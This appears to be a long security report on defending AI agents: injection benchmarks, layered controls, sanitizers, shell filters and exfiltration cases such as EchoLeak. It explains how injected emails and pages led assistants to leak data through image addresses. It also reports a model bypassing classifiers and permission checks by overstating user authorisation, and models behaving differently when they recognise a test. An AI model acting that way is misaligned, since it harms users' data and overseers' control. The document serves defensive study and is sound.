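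Google has published less. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) called Gemini 2.5 the company's most secure model family to date. According to VentureBeat, Google claimed stronger resistance to injection when it launched Gemini 3, but gave no number. A leaderboard from May 2026, Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, lists attack success rates of 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 27.2% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Those three figures come from one benchmark, whereas comparing the labs' own numbers is mostly pointless because one lab may replay known attacks while another lets the attacker adapt.

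None of these rates is for the flagship models of late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Anthropic's results have been improving, though. In June it reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's external benchmark, and in September it called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an indirect prompt injection benchmark.

### Generated code that is open to attack

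A coding model can also do harm when nobody has asked for any. Suppose a developer asks for a search page, and the model writes code that pastes the visitor's search term straight into a database query. The page works, so the developer publishes it, and later a visitor types in SQL, which the database then runs. A sandbox around the coding agent would not prevent this, because the flaw takes effect on the published website. The model could easily have avoided the flaw by writing a parameterised query, so it makes sense to train models to write secure code.

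The evidence that training has done this job is weak. The security company Endor Labs tested Claude Fable 5 with Claude Code on real software containing vulnerabilities, which the agent had to fix while keeping the software working. It scored 59.8% on the functional measure and 19.0% on the security measure. Fable's cybersecurity classifiers, which sometimes block benign work, may have lowered the score.

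This figure measures how well Fable 5 repairs existing flaws, not how often it writes new code that is open to script or command injection. Repairing someone else's flaw may well be harder than avoiding a new one. Still, an agent that does so badly when security is the task's whole purpose gives little reason to trust its code unchecked when nobody has mentioned security. Endor Labs adds that most of the cybersecurity benchmarks in Anthropic's launch materials measure how well a model finds and exploits flaws. A high score on those doesn't mean the model writes safe production code.

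### A tendency is not a guarantee

The main objection to relying on training is that it does not rule out any particular harm, even when it gives a model a very strong tendency to behave well. The companies that train the models agree. Anthropic writes that protection in the model layer "will never be 100% effective", and ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI still calls alignment its "primary lever" for preventing misaligned behaviour by its models, with monitoring as an additional layer.

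These positions are compatible because a guarantee is not always available. Once the user has copied the password stealer, no software control will stop it, so the only alternative to an imperfect refusal is no protection. Much the same is true when an agent is about to edit the wrong customer's record and every permission check passes. Where a hard limit is available, such as a database account that can't delete tables, trained behaviour that fails 0.1% of the time is a bad substitute.

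Trained behaviour can also change from one version of a model to the next. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that, with its biological classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests on a test about evading screening, although comparable early versions of previous models had refused. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on October 30, and the updated variant it received on November 6 refused every request. Retraining or reconfiguring a model can evidently repair a lapse within days, but here an outside tester had to report it first. Every variant with its full production safeguards refused throughout, so the classifiers compensated for the model's lapse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI also adjusted both models' refusal boundaries after finding that their resistance to jailbreaks had got worse,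 but that this only partly solved the problem.

A model can also misstate the context that is supposed to make its judgement valuable. While monitoring its internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found a few cases where the model bypassed a safety classifier or a faulty permission check, sometimes by exaggerating what the user had authorised. These cases, and others where it launched agents with permission checks disabled, made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Each time, the model was trying to finish the user's task, and no attacker was involved.

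Finally, a measured tendency may not carry over to real use if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, in which investigators used tools that read the model's internal states. In 43% of the audit transcripts, they found evidence that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction. The audit covered general behaviour rather than injection attacks in particular, so it cannot be used to correct the attack rates above, which are too low if models are more careful when they suspect a test.

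## The case for splitting the work between the two

Most large AI developers say that neither trained behaviour nor outside software is enough alone, and that each should do the part it is better at. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) set out an early and fairly detailed version of this position in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*. They argue that restrictions written in ordinary software lack the context a versatile agent needs and can make it much less useful. They add that models can use context, but attackers can still manipulate them, so their judgement isn't a strong enough guarantee.

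Support for splitting the work is now widespread. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for advice on securing AI agents and received more than 80 substantive comments in March 2026. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) summarises them and reports that filers including Perplexity and CrowdStrike wanted at least one deterministic layer outside the model. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* likewise recommends combining both kinds of defence and expecting some attacks to succeed.

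This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Many of the filers sell agents or security products, and they borrow from each other. *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, repeats Google's description of the combination almost word for word. Google's paper reports no test of whether the combination works better than either part alone.

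### Google's two layers

Google's policy engine intercepts each action an agent proposes before it runs. Its rules can depend on the action itself (whether it is irreversible or involves money), on the current context and on what the agent did earlier. The engine then allows the action, blocks it or asks the user.

In Google's example, a policy blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user to confirm purchases between $100 and $500. The paper doesn't mention purchases under $100, but they presumably go through without confirmation, which would leave those decisions to the model alone.

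Díaz and colleagues admit that it is hard to write rules for everything an agent might do. Rules also miss context. Suppose an agent reads a document and then sends an email. The user may have asked for a summary to go to a colleague, or the document may have contained an instruction to send its contents to a stranger. A simple rule about reading and sending treats both cases alike, so it must either block a useful feature or allow the leak. Google suggests blocking external email after an agent has processed data from a known suspicious source, unless the user approves, but this helps only if somebody already suspects the source.

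Google's other layer handles such cases with models. It includes adversarial training, smaller "guard models" that classify inputs and outputs, and models that estimate the chance that a plan will end badly. Díaz and colleagues consider these defences inadequate on their own for critical or irreversible actions, because the defences can fail unpredictably.

Willison (2025), in *An Introduction to Google’s Approach to AI Agent Security*, liked the policy engine, partly because users would not have to confirm everything, but had trouble seeing what defences without guarantees add. The email example answers this fairly well. Once the rules permit an agent to read documents and send email, something still has to distinguish a summary from a leak, and a model that usually gets this right is better than nothing. Willison's own advice is to remove one of the capabilities that make the leak possible,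 which is safer but gives up the feature.

### OpenAI's customer-service worker

OpenAI reaches a similar design by comparing an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds and gift cards. The employer wants these to go to customers who deserve them, but some customers will lie about a missing refund or make threats. The employer gives the worker rules but expects some deception to succeed, so software limits the refunds and flags likely phishing emails. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls a human would have in the agent's position and to build those.

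Google's developers have since built a demonstration of almost exactly this case, an agent that handles returns. Saboo and Dong (2026) describe it in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*. Software between the model and the database stops the agent from refunding more than the order total. Saboo and Dong don't consider it safe to rely on an instruction to the model, because an attacker may talk the model out of it and a model update may change how the model behaves. An attacker who completely fools the model still can't get a $10,000 refund on a $149 order. But a customer who lies about damage might get the $149, because the limit doesn't depend on whether the claim is true.

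The comparison with a human worker probably makes the problem look too easy. A lie that fools one employee may not fool the next, but copies of a model share the same weaknesses, so a limit that is sensible for one worker could be far too generous across thousands of agents. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Perplexity's response to NIST, also notes that desktop security assumes users who mostly mean well, fear the consequences of misconduct and act slowly. Agents act at machine speed. The controls on a human worker are therefore a reasonable minimum for agents.

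OpenAI uses source-sink analysis to decide where the controls should go. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which OpenAI defines as a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. For example, an attacker could use a web page that anyone can edit as the source and the system's ability to send information to a third party as the sink. A developer can examine each pair to see whether text from the source could affect what happens at the sink. If it could, removing either one closes that route, and a check between them can narrow it.

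Developers can easily leave a sink off the list. In its March 2026 submission to NIST, Anthropic gives the example of an agent without email access that passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. A rule against sending email would not have stopped the message. Listing every route by which information can leave is safer than listing the tools meant for sending it.

### Who is supposed to do what

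Google and OpenAI mostly describe products in which one company controls both the model and the software around it. Many agents have several suppliers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief published in June, calls agent security a shared responsibility and divides it as follows:

| Party | Role in the brief |
| --- | --- |
| Model developer | Anticipate how others will deploy the model, assess general risks, defend against prompt injection and help others build safeguards |
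| Deployer | Use sandboxes and least privilege, validate inputs and outputs, monitor behaviour and keep logs where appropriate |
| Tool or harness provider | Supply components that developers and deployers can integrate |
| Outside service, such as a shop's website | Possibly detect how much authority an agent has |
| User | Choose what to use the agent for, and grant or revoke permissions |

The Forum sensibly wants security guidance to match the layers each party controls. A shop that deploys a returns agent usually can't retrain the model, but it can limit refunds in its own database. The model's developer can train it to resist prompt injection but doesn't know the shop's refund policy.

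The table also shows that the brief lists what tool and harness providers supply but assigns them no security task, although much of the checking happens in the harness. As Bolin noted of Codex, tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. The brief also lists what deployers "can" do without requiring them to do it.

Practice seems to lag well behind even this. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) contrasts AI agents with cloud computing, where providers and customers share responsibility under defined models. It reports that developers of AI systems often leave security to the model through ambiguous prompts, or to users who can't fully assess the risks.

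### Where the accounts differ

In Google's scheme, the policy engine sets the hard limits. Anthropic told NIST that security is ultimately enforced in the execution environment, because the environment determines how much damage a fooled model can do. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) says that training, monitoring and outside testing are not a guarantee, even together, and that customers should choose an agent's tools, permissions and environment carefully.

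For ordinary ChatGPT use, OpenAI instead says that potentially dangerous actions and transmissions of sensitive data should not happen silently or without appropriate safeguards. Its link check, Safe Url, can meet that standard just by asking the user to confirm a transmission, even if the user then approves a leak by mistake.

For people who want more protection, OpenAI offers Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that relies on fixed limits. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that browsing in this mode uses only cached pages, and that OpenAI turns off some features entirely where it can't give strong deterministic guarantees. The company says most users don't need the mode. It is meant to protect against data leaving, and Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's help page as warning that an injection in a cached page or uploaded file could still make an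 answer less accurate.

The layers will sometimes disagree. Under Google's purchase policy, the engine blocks a $700 purchase however good the model's reasons are. A model can also make the system stricter, because a prediction that a plan is risky may trigger tighter rules. In Chrome, Google uses a separate model, isolated from untrusted content, to vet the agent's actions, and Google Cloud says this model can veto them. None of this weakens the fixed rules as long as each layer can only add a block. Write P(a) = 1 if the rules permit action a, and M(a) = 1 if the model does. If a runs only when

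P(a) ∧ M(a) = 1,

then a prohibited action never runs, whatever M(a) is.

The guarantee is lost if a model can change P(a) from 0 to 1. Google's paper comes close to allowing this when it recommends that permissions follow the user's current intent, for example by disabling file deletion during creative writing. Willison could imagine this working only if more AI were used to adjust the permissions, and an injection could influence that AI too. Google also recommends enforceable maximum permissions, which would limit the problem. A model could then narrow the permissions or restore them up to the maximum, but only the maximum would be guaranteed.

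The term "policy engine" no longer necessarily means that the rules are fixed. Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* uses it for a service that checks tool calls against the user's intent and rules written in ordinary language. UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise* traces the design to Eugene Bagdasarian and Lillian Tsai. Judging intent almost certainly requires a model, so this engine might not provide the hard limits Google described in 2025.

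The companies also disagree about whether the model is the first line of defence or a supplement. OpenAI relies on safety training first and keeps the software check for attacks that get past it. Google calls the policy engine layer 1 and uses models to cover what its rules miss. Perplexity's response to NIST calls deterministic enforcement the "last line of defense", after input filters that reduce the number of attacks and a model that makes the remaining attacks harder to carry out.

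The model comes first partly because software can check an action only after the model proposes it. How often the software has to step in matters more. If the model resists nearly every attack, a check that interrupts the user is tolerable because it is rare. With a weaker model, the same check would interrupt constantly, and people would start approving actions without reading them. A fixed block avoids this problem, but it must be narrow enough not to stop ordinary work.

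### Which layer answers for a given harm

Using both the model and external controls can leave it unclear who is responsible for a failure. Suppose an agent reads a malicious document and emails a customer list to a stranger. The model's developer says that no model resists every injection and that the deployer should have restricted outgoing email. The deployer replies that it chose a model trained to resist injection, and that no simple rule could have distinguished this email from an ordinary summary. The user had approved the email, along with dozens of others that day. Everyone followed the advice to use several layers, but nobody had committed to preventing this leak.

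Several recent papers describe this problem. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) follows the chain from developer to operator, user, agent, tools and action, and concludes that no link is obviously responsible and that attackers can exploit the confusion. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) warns that responsibility can spread until nobody "can meaningfully answer for the result", and *No One to Blame* (2026) describes the same problem inside single organisations whose teams share responsibility. Li and Zhao at least have a clear answer for actions that exceed the user's authority. If the outside engine allows one, the engine or its rules have failed.

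The best reply is to divide the work separately for each harm. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes allocating responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Under that test, the deployer should be responsible for an oversized refund, because it knows the refund policy and controls the database. The developer should be responsible for a model that readily writes a password stealer, because the deployer can't confine a program that a user copies elsewhere.

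The emailed customer list is a harder case. The deployer could have prevented the leak by forbidding external email once the agent had read untrusted text, but that would have removed the "summarize and send" feature. If the deployer keeps the feature, it accepts that the model and the user will fail to catch some leaks. That may be a reasonable choice, but the deployer should acknowledge having made it.

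*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this division. Each layer has a contract under which, if its assumption holds, it delivers a guarantee with a stated probability. That guarantee becomes the next layer's assumption. In the paper's example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms and not to disturb anyone during rest periods.

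1. The user layer checks the plan against the request and the rules, and rejects a visit during rest hours.
2. The operational layer checks the current surroundings, and blocks one room because a clinical procedure is under way.
3. The functional layer controls the robot's movement while it carries out the plan.

After an accident, investigators could look for the layer whose assumption held but whose guarantee failed. But when contracts are probabilistic, a single failure doesn't prove that anyone broke one. The paper is also a proposal, and its open problems include estimating the probabilities from real use. It covers only controls outside the model's weights, not training. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, similarly argues that accountability can be specified and broken into parts, but it doesn't claim that its own architecture works.

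Dividing responsibility by harm also works only if someone has identified the harm. Anthropic describes an agent that is barred from the personnel system but works out salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters, all of which it has permission to read. A deployer who had promised only to keep the agent out of the personnel system would have kept that promise, even though the agent still worked out the salaries.

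For now, the parties can mostly decide for themselves what to promise. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect that to change if NIST publishes a standard, even a voluntary one, because courts would probably use it to judge whether a company had taken reasonable care, and insurers and government buyers might write it into their terms.

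## Web pages, links and images: what a sanitizer can guarantee

Websites have displayed text written by strangers for decades, so web developers have had more practice applying fixed rules to web pages than to any other place where output is used. Those rules now come close to guaranteeing that a model's answer won't run as a script in the reader's page, but they do much less to stop private data from leaking through the address of a link or image.

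### One answer on its way to the page

Take the chatbot's answer about puffins again. This time it has a word in bold, the phrase "weighs < 1 kg", a link to a bird charity and a photograph. A typical chat application handles it like this:

1. A Markdown parser turns the answer into HTML. It also escapes the less-than sign, writing it as `&lt;`.
2. The sanitizer parses the HTML into a tree, in this case a paragraph that contains a bold element, some text, a link and an image.
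3. It compares each element with an allowlist. This application allows paragraphs, bold type, links and images, so everything stays. A `script` element would go.
4. It checks each element's attributes. The link and the image keep their addresses. An attribute that runs code when the reader clicks would go, and so would an address that starts with `javascript:`, because the browser would run the rest of it as code.
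5. The sanitizer writes the tree out as text again.
6. The browser parses that text and builds the page.
7. Before fetching the photograph, the browser consults the page's content security policy (CSP), a set of rules from the application about where scripts, images and other resources may come from. If the photograph's server is on the list, the browser fetches it.

The reader sees exactly what the model wrote. If the application had escaped the HTML from step 1 instead of sanitizing it, the page would be just as safe from scripts, but the reader would see raw tags where the bold type, link and picture should be.

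### Escaping depends on where the text lands

Suppose the model captions the photograph: The "clown of the sea". The application displays the caption under the picture and copies it into the image's description attribute, which screen readers use. The quotation marks are harmless under the picture, but inside the attribute the first one ends the value early, and the browser reads the rest of the caption as further attributes. This caption only garbles the description, but an attacker could use the same flaw to add an attribute that runs code. The application therefore has to encode quotation marks in the attribute, though not under the picture.

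A `javascript:` address can run code without containing any character that HTML escaping would change, so the application has to check how the address begins. HTML escaping also does not make text inside a script safe, because that text follows JavaScript's rules.

Developers who choose the encoding by hand will sometimes choose wrongly. A template system with contextual auto-escaping detects where each value will appear and applies the right encoding. Google's *Secure by Design*, which describes the company's web frameworks, lists this among the controls that application developers get automatically.

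### When the sanitizer and the browser disagree

Steps 2 and 6 both parse the answer, and the two parses can give different results. Braun's *Why the Sanitizer API is just setHTML()* explains that HTML may change when a program parses it, writes it out and parses it again, partly because its meaning depends on the element around it. Most sanitizer libraries parse the text as if it stood alone in a new document, but the application may then insert the result somewhere else, such as inside a table. An attacker can therefore write text that is harmless in the first parse and becomes a script in the second, which is called mutation XSS (cross-site scripting). This can happen even when the allowlist is sound, because the sanitizer checked a different tree from the one the browser built.

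Braun helped specify a sanitizer built into the browser that avoids the second parse. A page calls `setHTML()` on the element that will hold the text. The browser parses the text once, in the context of that element, removes whatever is not allowed and inserts the remaining tree directly. By design, the function returns no text that a developer could paste somewhere else.

A developer can't switch the protection off by mistake. `setHTML()` always removes scripts, embedded frames and attributes that run code, even if the developer's configuration allows them, according to MDN's reference page *Element*. WHATWG's *Dynamic markup insertion*, a chapter of the HTML standard, says that any configuration that let such markup through would be a bug.

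The same chapter lists what the sanitizer can't prevent. If a developer reads the cleaned HTML back as text and inserts it with an older method, mutation XSS becomes possible again. Some JavaScript libraries also act on markup that looks inert, so the page's own code may turn it into a running script. And the guarantee covers only HTML that passes through the sanitizer, which excludes any script the server has already put in the page.

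Browser support for the Sanitizer API is incomplete. Firefox 148 was the first browser to ship the standard version, in February 2026, according to Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML*. *Safe DOM manipulation with the Sanitizer API* on web.dev lists support in Chrome and Edge from version 146, although Web Platform DX's *Sanitizer API* still showed both as lacking it in June. Neither source lists support in Safari, so sites that support Safari users still need a sanitizer library as a fallback.

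A related feature, Trusted Types, makes the browser reject plain text at the places where a page's code could turn it into a script. The code must first pass the text through an approved policy, so reviewers can check a few policies instead of the whole program. In April 2026, Can I use's *Trusted Types for DOM manipulation* listed the feature as available in Chrome, Edge and Safari and switched off by default in Firefox. In PortSwigger's *Internal deployment has nullified elusive, complex threat since 2019*, the researcher Bentkowski points out that a policy might still rely on a sanitizer that attackers can bypass.

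### Content security policies and isolated frames

A content security policy can stop a script that the sanitizer missed. In the strict form that Google uses, the server puts a fresh random value in each page, and the browser runs only scripts that carry that value. An attacker who plants a script in a model's answer can't know the value in advance.

A chat window can be even stricter, because an answer normally doesn't need scripts. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) recommends blocking all scripts, loading images only from the application's own servers, and sending any other permitted request through an internal proxy. Under that policy, the puffin photograph would load only if the application fetched it for the reader.

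None of this helps when the user has asked for something that runs, such as a small game or an interactive chart. A sanitizer would break the game or chart by removing its script, and escaping would display the source code. The application could have the model fill in a fixed interface format instead of writing code, but otherwise it has to confine the script.

Browsers can isolate a script in a frame, a page within the page that the browser treats as a separate website. The script can draw and respond to clicks, but it can't read the surrounding conversation or use the reader's login. It may still be able to contact outside servers, so the frame also needs network rules. OpenAI runs the applications that its models build in ChatGPT Canvas in a sandbox, which it says can detect unexpected communications and ask the user for consent.

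### Google's record with script injection

In a talk published by Conffab as *Eliminating XSS by adopting Trusted Types*, a Google security engineer says that script injection flaws accounted for more than a third of what the company paid outside researchers for reporting flaws in 2018. *Securing the Tangled Web*, an early account from 2014 of preventing these flaws through software design, calls them "deceptively simple in cause and remedy" but surprisingly hard to prevent in large projects.

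Google reports that it has cut such vulnerabilities more than tenfold while its number of web applications grew. Hundreds of complex applications use its most secure frameworks, and together they had fewer than one report of script injection a year over three years.

These are Google's own figures, and they count reports, so they would also have fallen if researchers had stopped looking. That seems unlikely, because Google was raising its rewards over the same period. It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from escaping by default, because the frameworks apply the 21 controls on Google's list together, and 11 of those are aimed at injection. To plant a script through stored text, for example, an attacker has to get past the rules for building responses, the template system and the strict CSP.

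The figures cover web applications in general. They should also apply to chatbots that display answers as plain text, because a template system escapes a string the same way whether a person or a model wrote it. They are weaker evidence for chatbots that display formatted answers, because those chatbots rely on a sanitizer and its allowlist.

### A clean address can still carry a secret

Suppose a web page has injected instructions into the puffin conversation, and the model adds the user's phone number to the photograph's address. The allowlist permits both image elements and ordinary web addresses, so the sanitizer removes nothing. Unless the CSP blocks the photograph's server, the browser sends the phone number there when it requests the image.

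The sanitizer leaves ordinary web addresses in place by design, because one that removed every address would be of little use on the web. An earlier draft of the browser standard, WICG's *HTML Sanitizer API*, says that the API handles `javascript:` addresses "but not navigations in general". MDN's *Default sanitizer configuration* shows that links keep their addresses by default, and Salesforce's *HTML Allowlist for Lightning Web Security* keeps both links and images.

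Stricter rules about the form of an address don't solve the problem. A long run of letters and digits might be a secret or the photograph's filename. Reddy and Gujral suggest removing the parameters after the question mark, but Microsoft notes that an attacker can also put the data in the path or part of the server's name.

How much safer a link is than an image depends on whether the app showing it waits for the reader to click before requesting the address. PromptArmor, a security company, warned in February 2026 that messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram fetch links to generate previews, so when an agent posts a link there, the app may request the address before anyone clicks.

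### Why OpenAI checks the address and not the site

OpenAI says that allowing only well-known websites wasn't enough for ChatGPT, for two reasons. Many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a request can start at a trusted site and end at an attacker's. People also visit far more than a handful of popular sites, so a strict list would produce frequent warnings that users learn to click through.

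Agents often write addresses that lead somewhere other than the first site named. *LLM WikiLeaks* (2026) examined 23,547 distinct addresses written by agents and found that 30.0% passed through another service, such as a link shortener. Checking the first site in those addresses would have done little to identify the destination.

OpenAI's Safe Url checks the whole link address instead. ChatGPT fetches an address automatically only if it exactly matches one that an independent crawler has already recorded. Otherwise, the software tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.

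The address of the charity's puffin photograph will probably match, because a crawler can find it on a public page, but the same address with a phone number added almost certainly will not. Many harmless addresses, such as those of a page published a minute ago or a private document, will also fail to match, so the rule still produces some unnecessary warnings.

The rule is strong because nobody can write a new secret into an address that the crawler recorded beforehand. The model still chooses which recorded address to fetch, however, and that choice can depend on the secret. If an attacker can observe visits to N of the recorded addresses, one fetch reveals at most

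log₂ N bits.

A choice among 36 addresses can carry about 5.2 bits, roughly one letter or digit, and a choice among 1,000 can carry about 10 bits. An unrestricted address could carry a whole paragraph. The rule therefore slows leaks considerably but doesn't stop them. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on Johann Rehberger's security blog Embrace The Red, describes this limit and says that OpenAI acknowledges it. Rehberger suggests preventing an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, which would further reduce how much data could leak.

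Claude had a similar weakness until July 2026. Its fetch tool could open only exact addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already fetched. Willison reports that a researcher, Ayush Paul, used a website's links to learn a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed this by no longer letting the tool follow links on fetched pages.

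A rule also works only where developers apply it. Rehberger reported the image leak to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023. Microsoft fixed Bing Chat that May with a CSP that generally prevented images from loading. OpenAI added its first address check in December but left it out of some places, including the ChatGPT apps for macOS and iOS. Rehberger later found ways past the check, and OpenAI strengthened it around August 2025.

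Lockdown Mode goes further for users willing to lose some features. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page says that ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers when the mode is on, and that users can't approve network access for code in Canvas. OpenAI says the mode "does not guarantee data exfiltration cannot happen", because some risk may remain from connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques.

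### EchoLeak: three filters and one email

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could extract a company's internal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee an email. The employee didn't have to click anything. When they later asked Copilot a question about their work, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the email's hidden instructions. Its answer contained an image whose address included internal data, and the employee's software requested the image automatically.

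Microsoft had three relevant defences in place, and the attack got past all of them:

| Defence | Type | What it missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier that looked for injected instructions | Probabilistic | The email read like an ordinary request to a colleague |
| Filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers | Deterministic | It recognised one way of writing a link in Markdown but not another |
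| Content security policy that limited where images could come from | Deterministic | It allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request |

The two deterministic controls followed their rules, but the rules were too narrow. The link filter missed a link that the display software recognised, much as a sanitizer fails when it parses text differently from the browser. Microsoft could have avoided the mismatch by filtering after the Markdown parser had run, because the parser turns both notations into the same kind of link. The CSP failed in the way OpenAI describes for site allowlists. The browser contacted an approved server, which then contacted the attacker's.

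Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't have to do anything, and the flaw became public on June 11. The company said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content. They add that the patches reportedly let organisations restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. Cleaning the incoming email doesn't prevent the model from writing such a link, so the filter on its answers still has to recognise every link notation.

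Reddy and Gujral also include a table of which defences would stop each step of such an attack. They describe its entries as test results in one passage but say elsewhere that they ran no experiments, so the table is best read as informed reasoning. According to the table, address allowlists and a strict CSP would block the leak. EchoLeak went through an allowlist, so this is true only if no approved server forwards requests to unapproved ones.

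### Other places where the answer gets displayed

No script ran in EchoLeak or in the next two cases, so a perfect defence against script injection would not have prevented any of them.

Salesforce's Agentforce, an assistant for sales staff, had a CSP that blocked images from untrusted sites. Willison recounts that researchers at Noma Security found in 2025 that the policy still allowed a domain Salesforce no longer controlled, because its registration had expired. They registered the domain and showed that instructions hidden in a sales enquiry could make the assistant leak customer data to it through an image. The browser enforced the policy correctly when it loaded the image, since the domain was on the list of allowed sites. Salesforce corrected the list and then added a separate rule that stops the agent from generating links to untrusted domains.

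In May 2026, a similar problem came to light in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. The agent could send email to the user's own inbox without asking, and those messages could contain outside images that loaded when the user opened them. An injected instruction could therefore leak links that let anyone download the user's files.

Even a correct filter can act too late. Many chatbots display an answer while the model is still writing it, so the browser may request an image before a filter has checked the finished text. The security blog post *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* (trackr.live) attributes another Copilot leak from 2026, called SearchLeak, to a similar timing flaw. The HTML standard now includes versions of `setHTML()` that sanitize text as it arrives. These remove scripts before they can run, but an application that allows images still has to check each image address before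 the browser receives it.

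## Shell commands and generated code: filters and sandboxes

A sanitizer can keep bold type and drop a script because the HTML standard defines what each element does on every machine. Shell commands have no such standard, and a command usually starts a program, so the effect depends on that program and on the files on the machine.

Coding agents often run `npm test` to test a JavaScript project. This runs whatever test command is listed in the project's `package.json` file. If someone changes that entry, `npm test` does something different, and a filter that checks only the text `npm test` can't detect the change.

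An agent can also produce the same effect in many ways. For example, it can delete a folder with the usual delete command, a search tool that has a delete option, the project's build script or a line of Python. A filter that looks only for the delete command will miss the other three.

### Why no filter can predict every program

Agents also write new programs and run them. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, applies to any behaviour that some programs have and others don't. It shows that no procedure can, even in principle, correctly determine for every program whether it has that behaviour when it runs. The theorem doesn't cover questions about what a program's text looks like.

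No checker can correctly determine for every script whether running it would delete the customer database. For any calculation P that doesn't touch the database, one could write a script that runs P and then deletes the database. The script deletes the database only if P finishes, so a checker that was always correct would also reveal whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

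Checking is still useful. A checker can be right about most scripts, and it can catch every dangerous one if it blocks whatever it can't show to be safe, though it will then block some harmless scripts too. A developer can also restrict what the model may write so that a checker can always tell whether it is safe, which is roughly what an HTML allowlist does. But if the model may write any program, no filter can always tell correctly, before the program runs, whether it is safe.

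Rice's theorem is no obstacle to a sandbox, because a sandbox doesn't have to predict what a script will do. If the script tries to delete the database, the sandbox blocks that request to the operating system when the script makes it.

### Denylists, allowlists and separated arguments

A denylist of dangerous commands is the weakest filter. Wang and Zheng (2026) point out in *Sandlock* that blocking programs by name can't contain hostile code, because the code can rename a blocked program or do the same job itself.

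An allowlist is stronger, but its entries can be too broad. A rule that allows Python allows anything that can be written in Python. According to usage data Anthropic published for June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python or Node, which Anthropic calls "essentially equivalent in practice".

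Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the last two figures are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule. Nearly everyone who wrote a rule ended up allowing almost anything in the first case, and about half did in the second. Such broad rules are understandable because a coding agent spends much of its time running programs it has just written, and a narrower rule would keep interrupting it. Claude Code's auto mode now ignores these rules because they would let commands skip the model that reviews them.

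Even a narrow rule depends on parsing the command correctly. Claude Code had a check for read-only commands, but *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that alternative spellings could get other commands past it. The check parsed the text differently from the shell, much as a sanitizer can parse a page differently from the browser. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.93.

The nearest equivalent of a parameterised query is to run the program without a shell. The harness starts the program directly and passes each argument as a separate item, so nothing scans the text for special characters. The semicolon in a file called `notes; draft.txt` is then just part of the name, whereas a shell would treat it as the end of a command.

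Passing arguments separately works well for a narrow tool, such as one that formats whichever file the model names, because the developer chooses the program and the model supplies only a value. The harness should still check that the program won't parse that value as one of its options. Separation offers little protection for a general-purpose shell tool, where the model also chooses the program. For example, the model can choose Python and pass it code to run as a single argument.

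### How well a command filter does

CARE is a filter that judges each shell command just before it runs. It handles a command like this:

1. It rewrites the command in a standard form, which includes decoding some kinds of disguised text, without running any of it.
2. Fixed rules score the command on what the program does (s_sem), which files it touches (s_path), whether it matches any of 139 known patterns (s_pat) and whether its structure is suspicious (s_struct).
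3. CARE adds these up as 0.3 s_sem + 0.3 s_path + 0.3 s_pat + 0.1 s_struct. A total below 0.15 lets the command run, and a total of 0.35 or more blocks it.
4. Between those values, CARE blocks the command if one kind of evidence is strong enough, and otherwise asks a language model to decide.

The file score distinguishes reading from writing. Reading a system file that lists the Linux version is routine, while adding a line to settings that apply to every user of the machine is not. Files that hold secrets score high even when a command only reads them.

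Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 220 dangerous and 329 safe commands, along with other filters:

| Filter | Dangerous commands caught | Safe commands blocked | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 text patterns | 17.3% | 0.0% | 0.01 ms |
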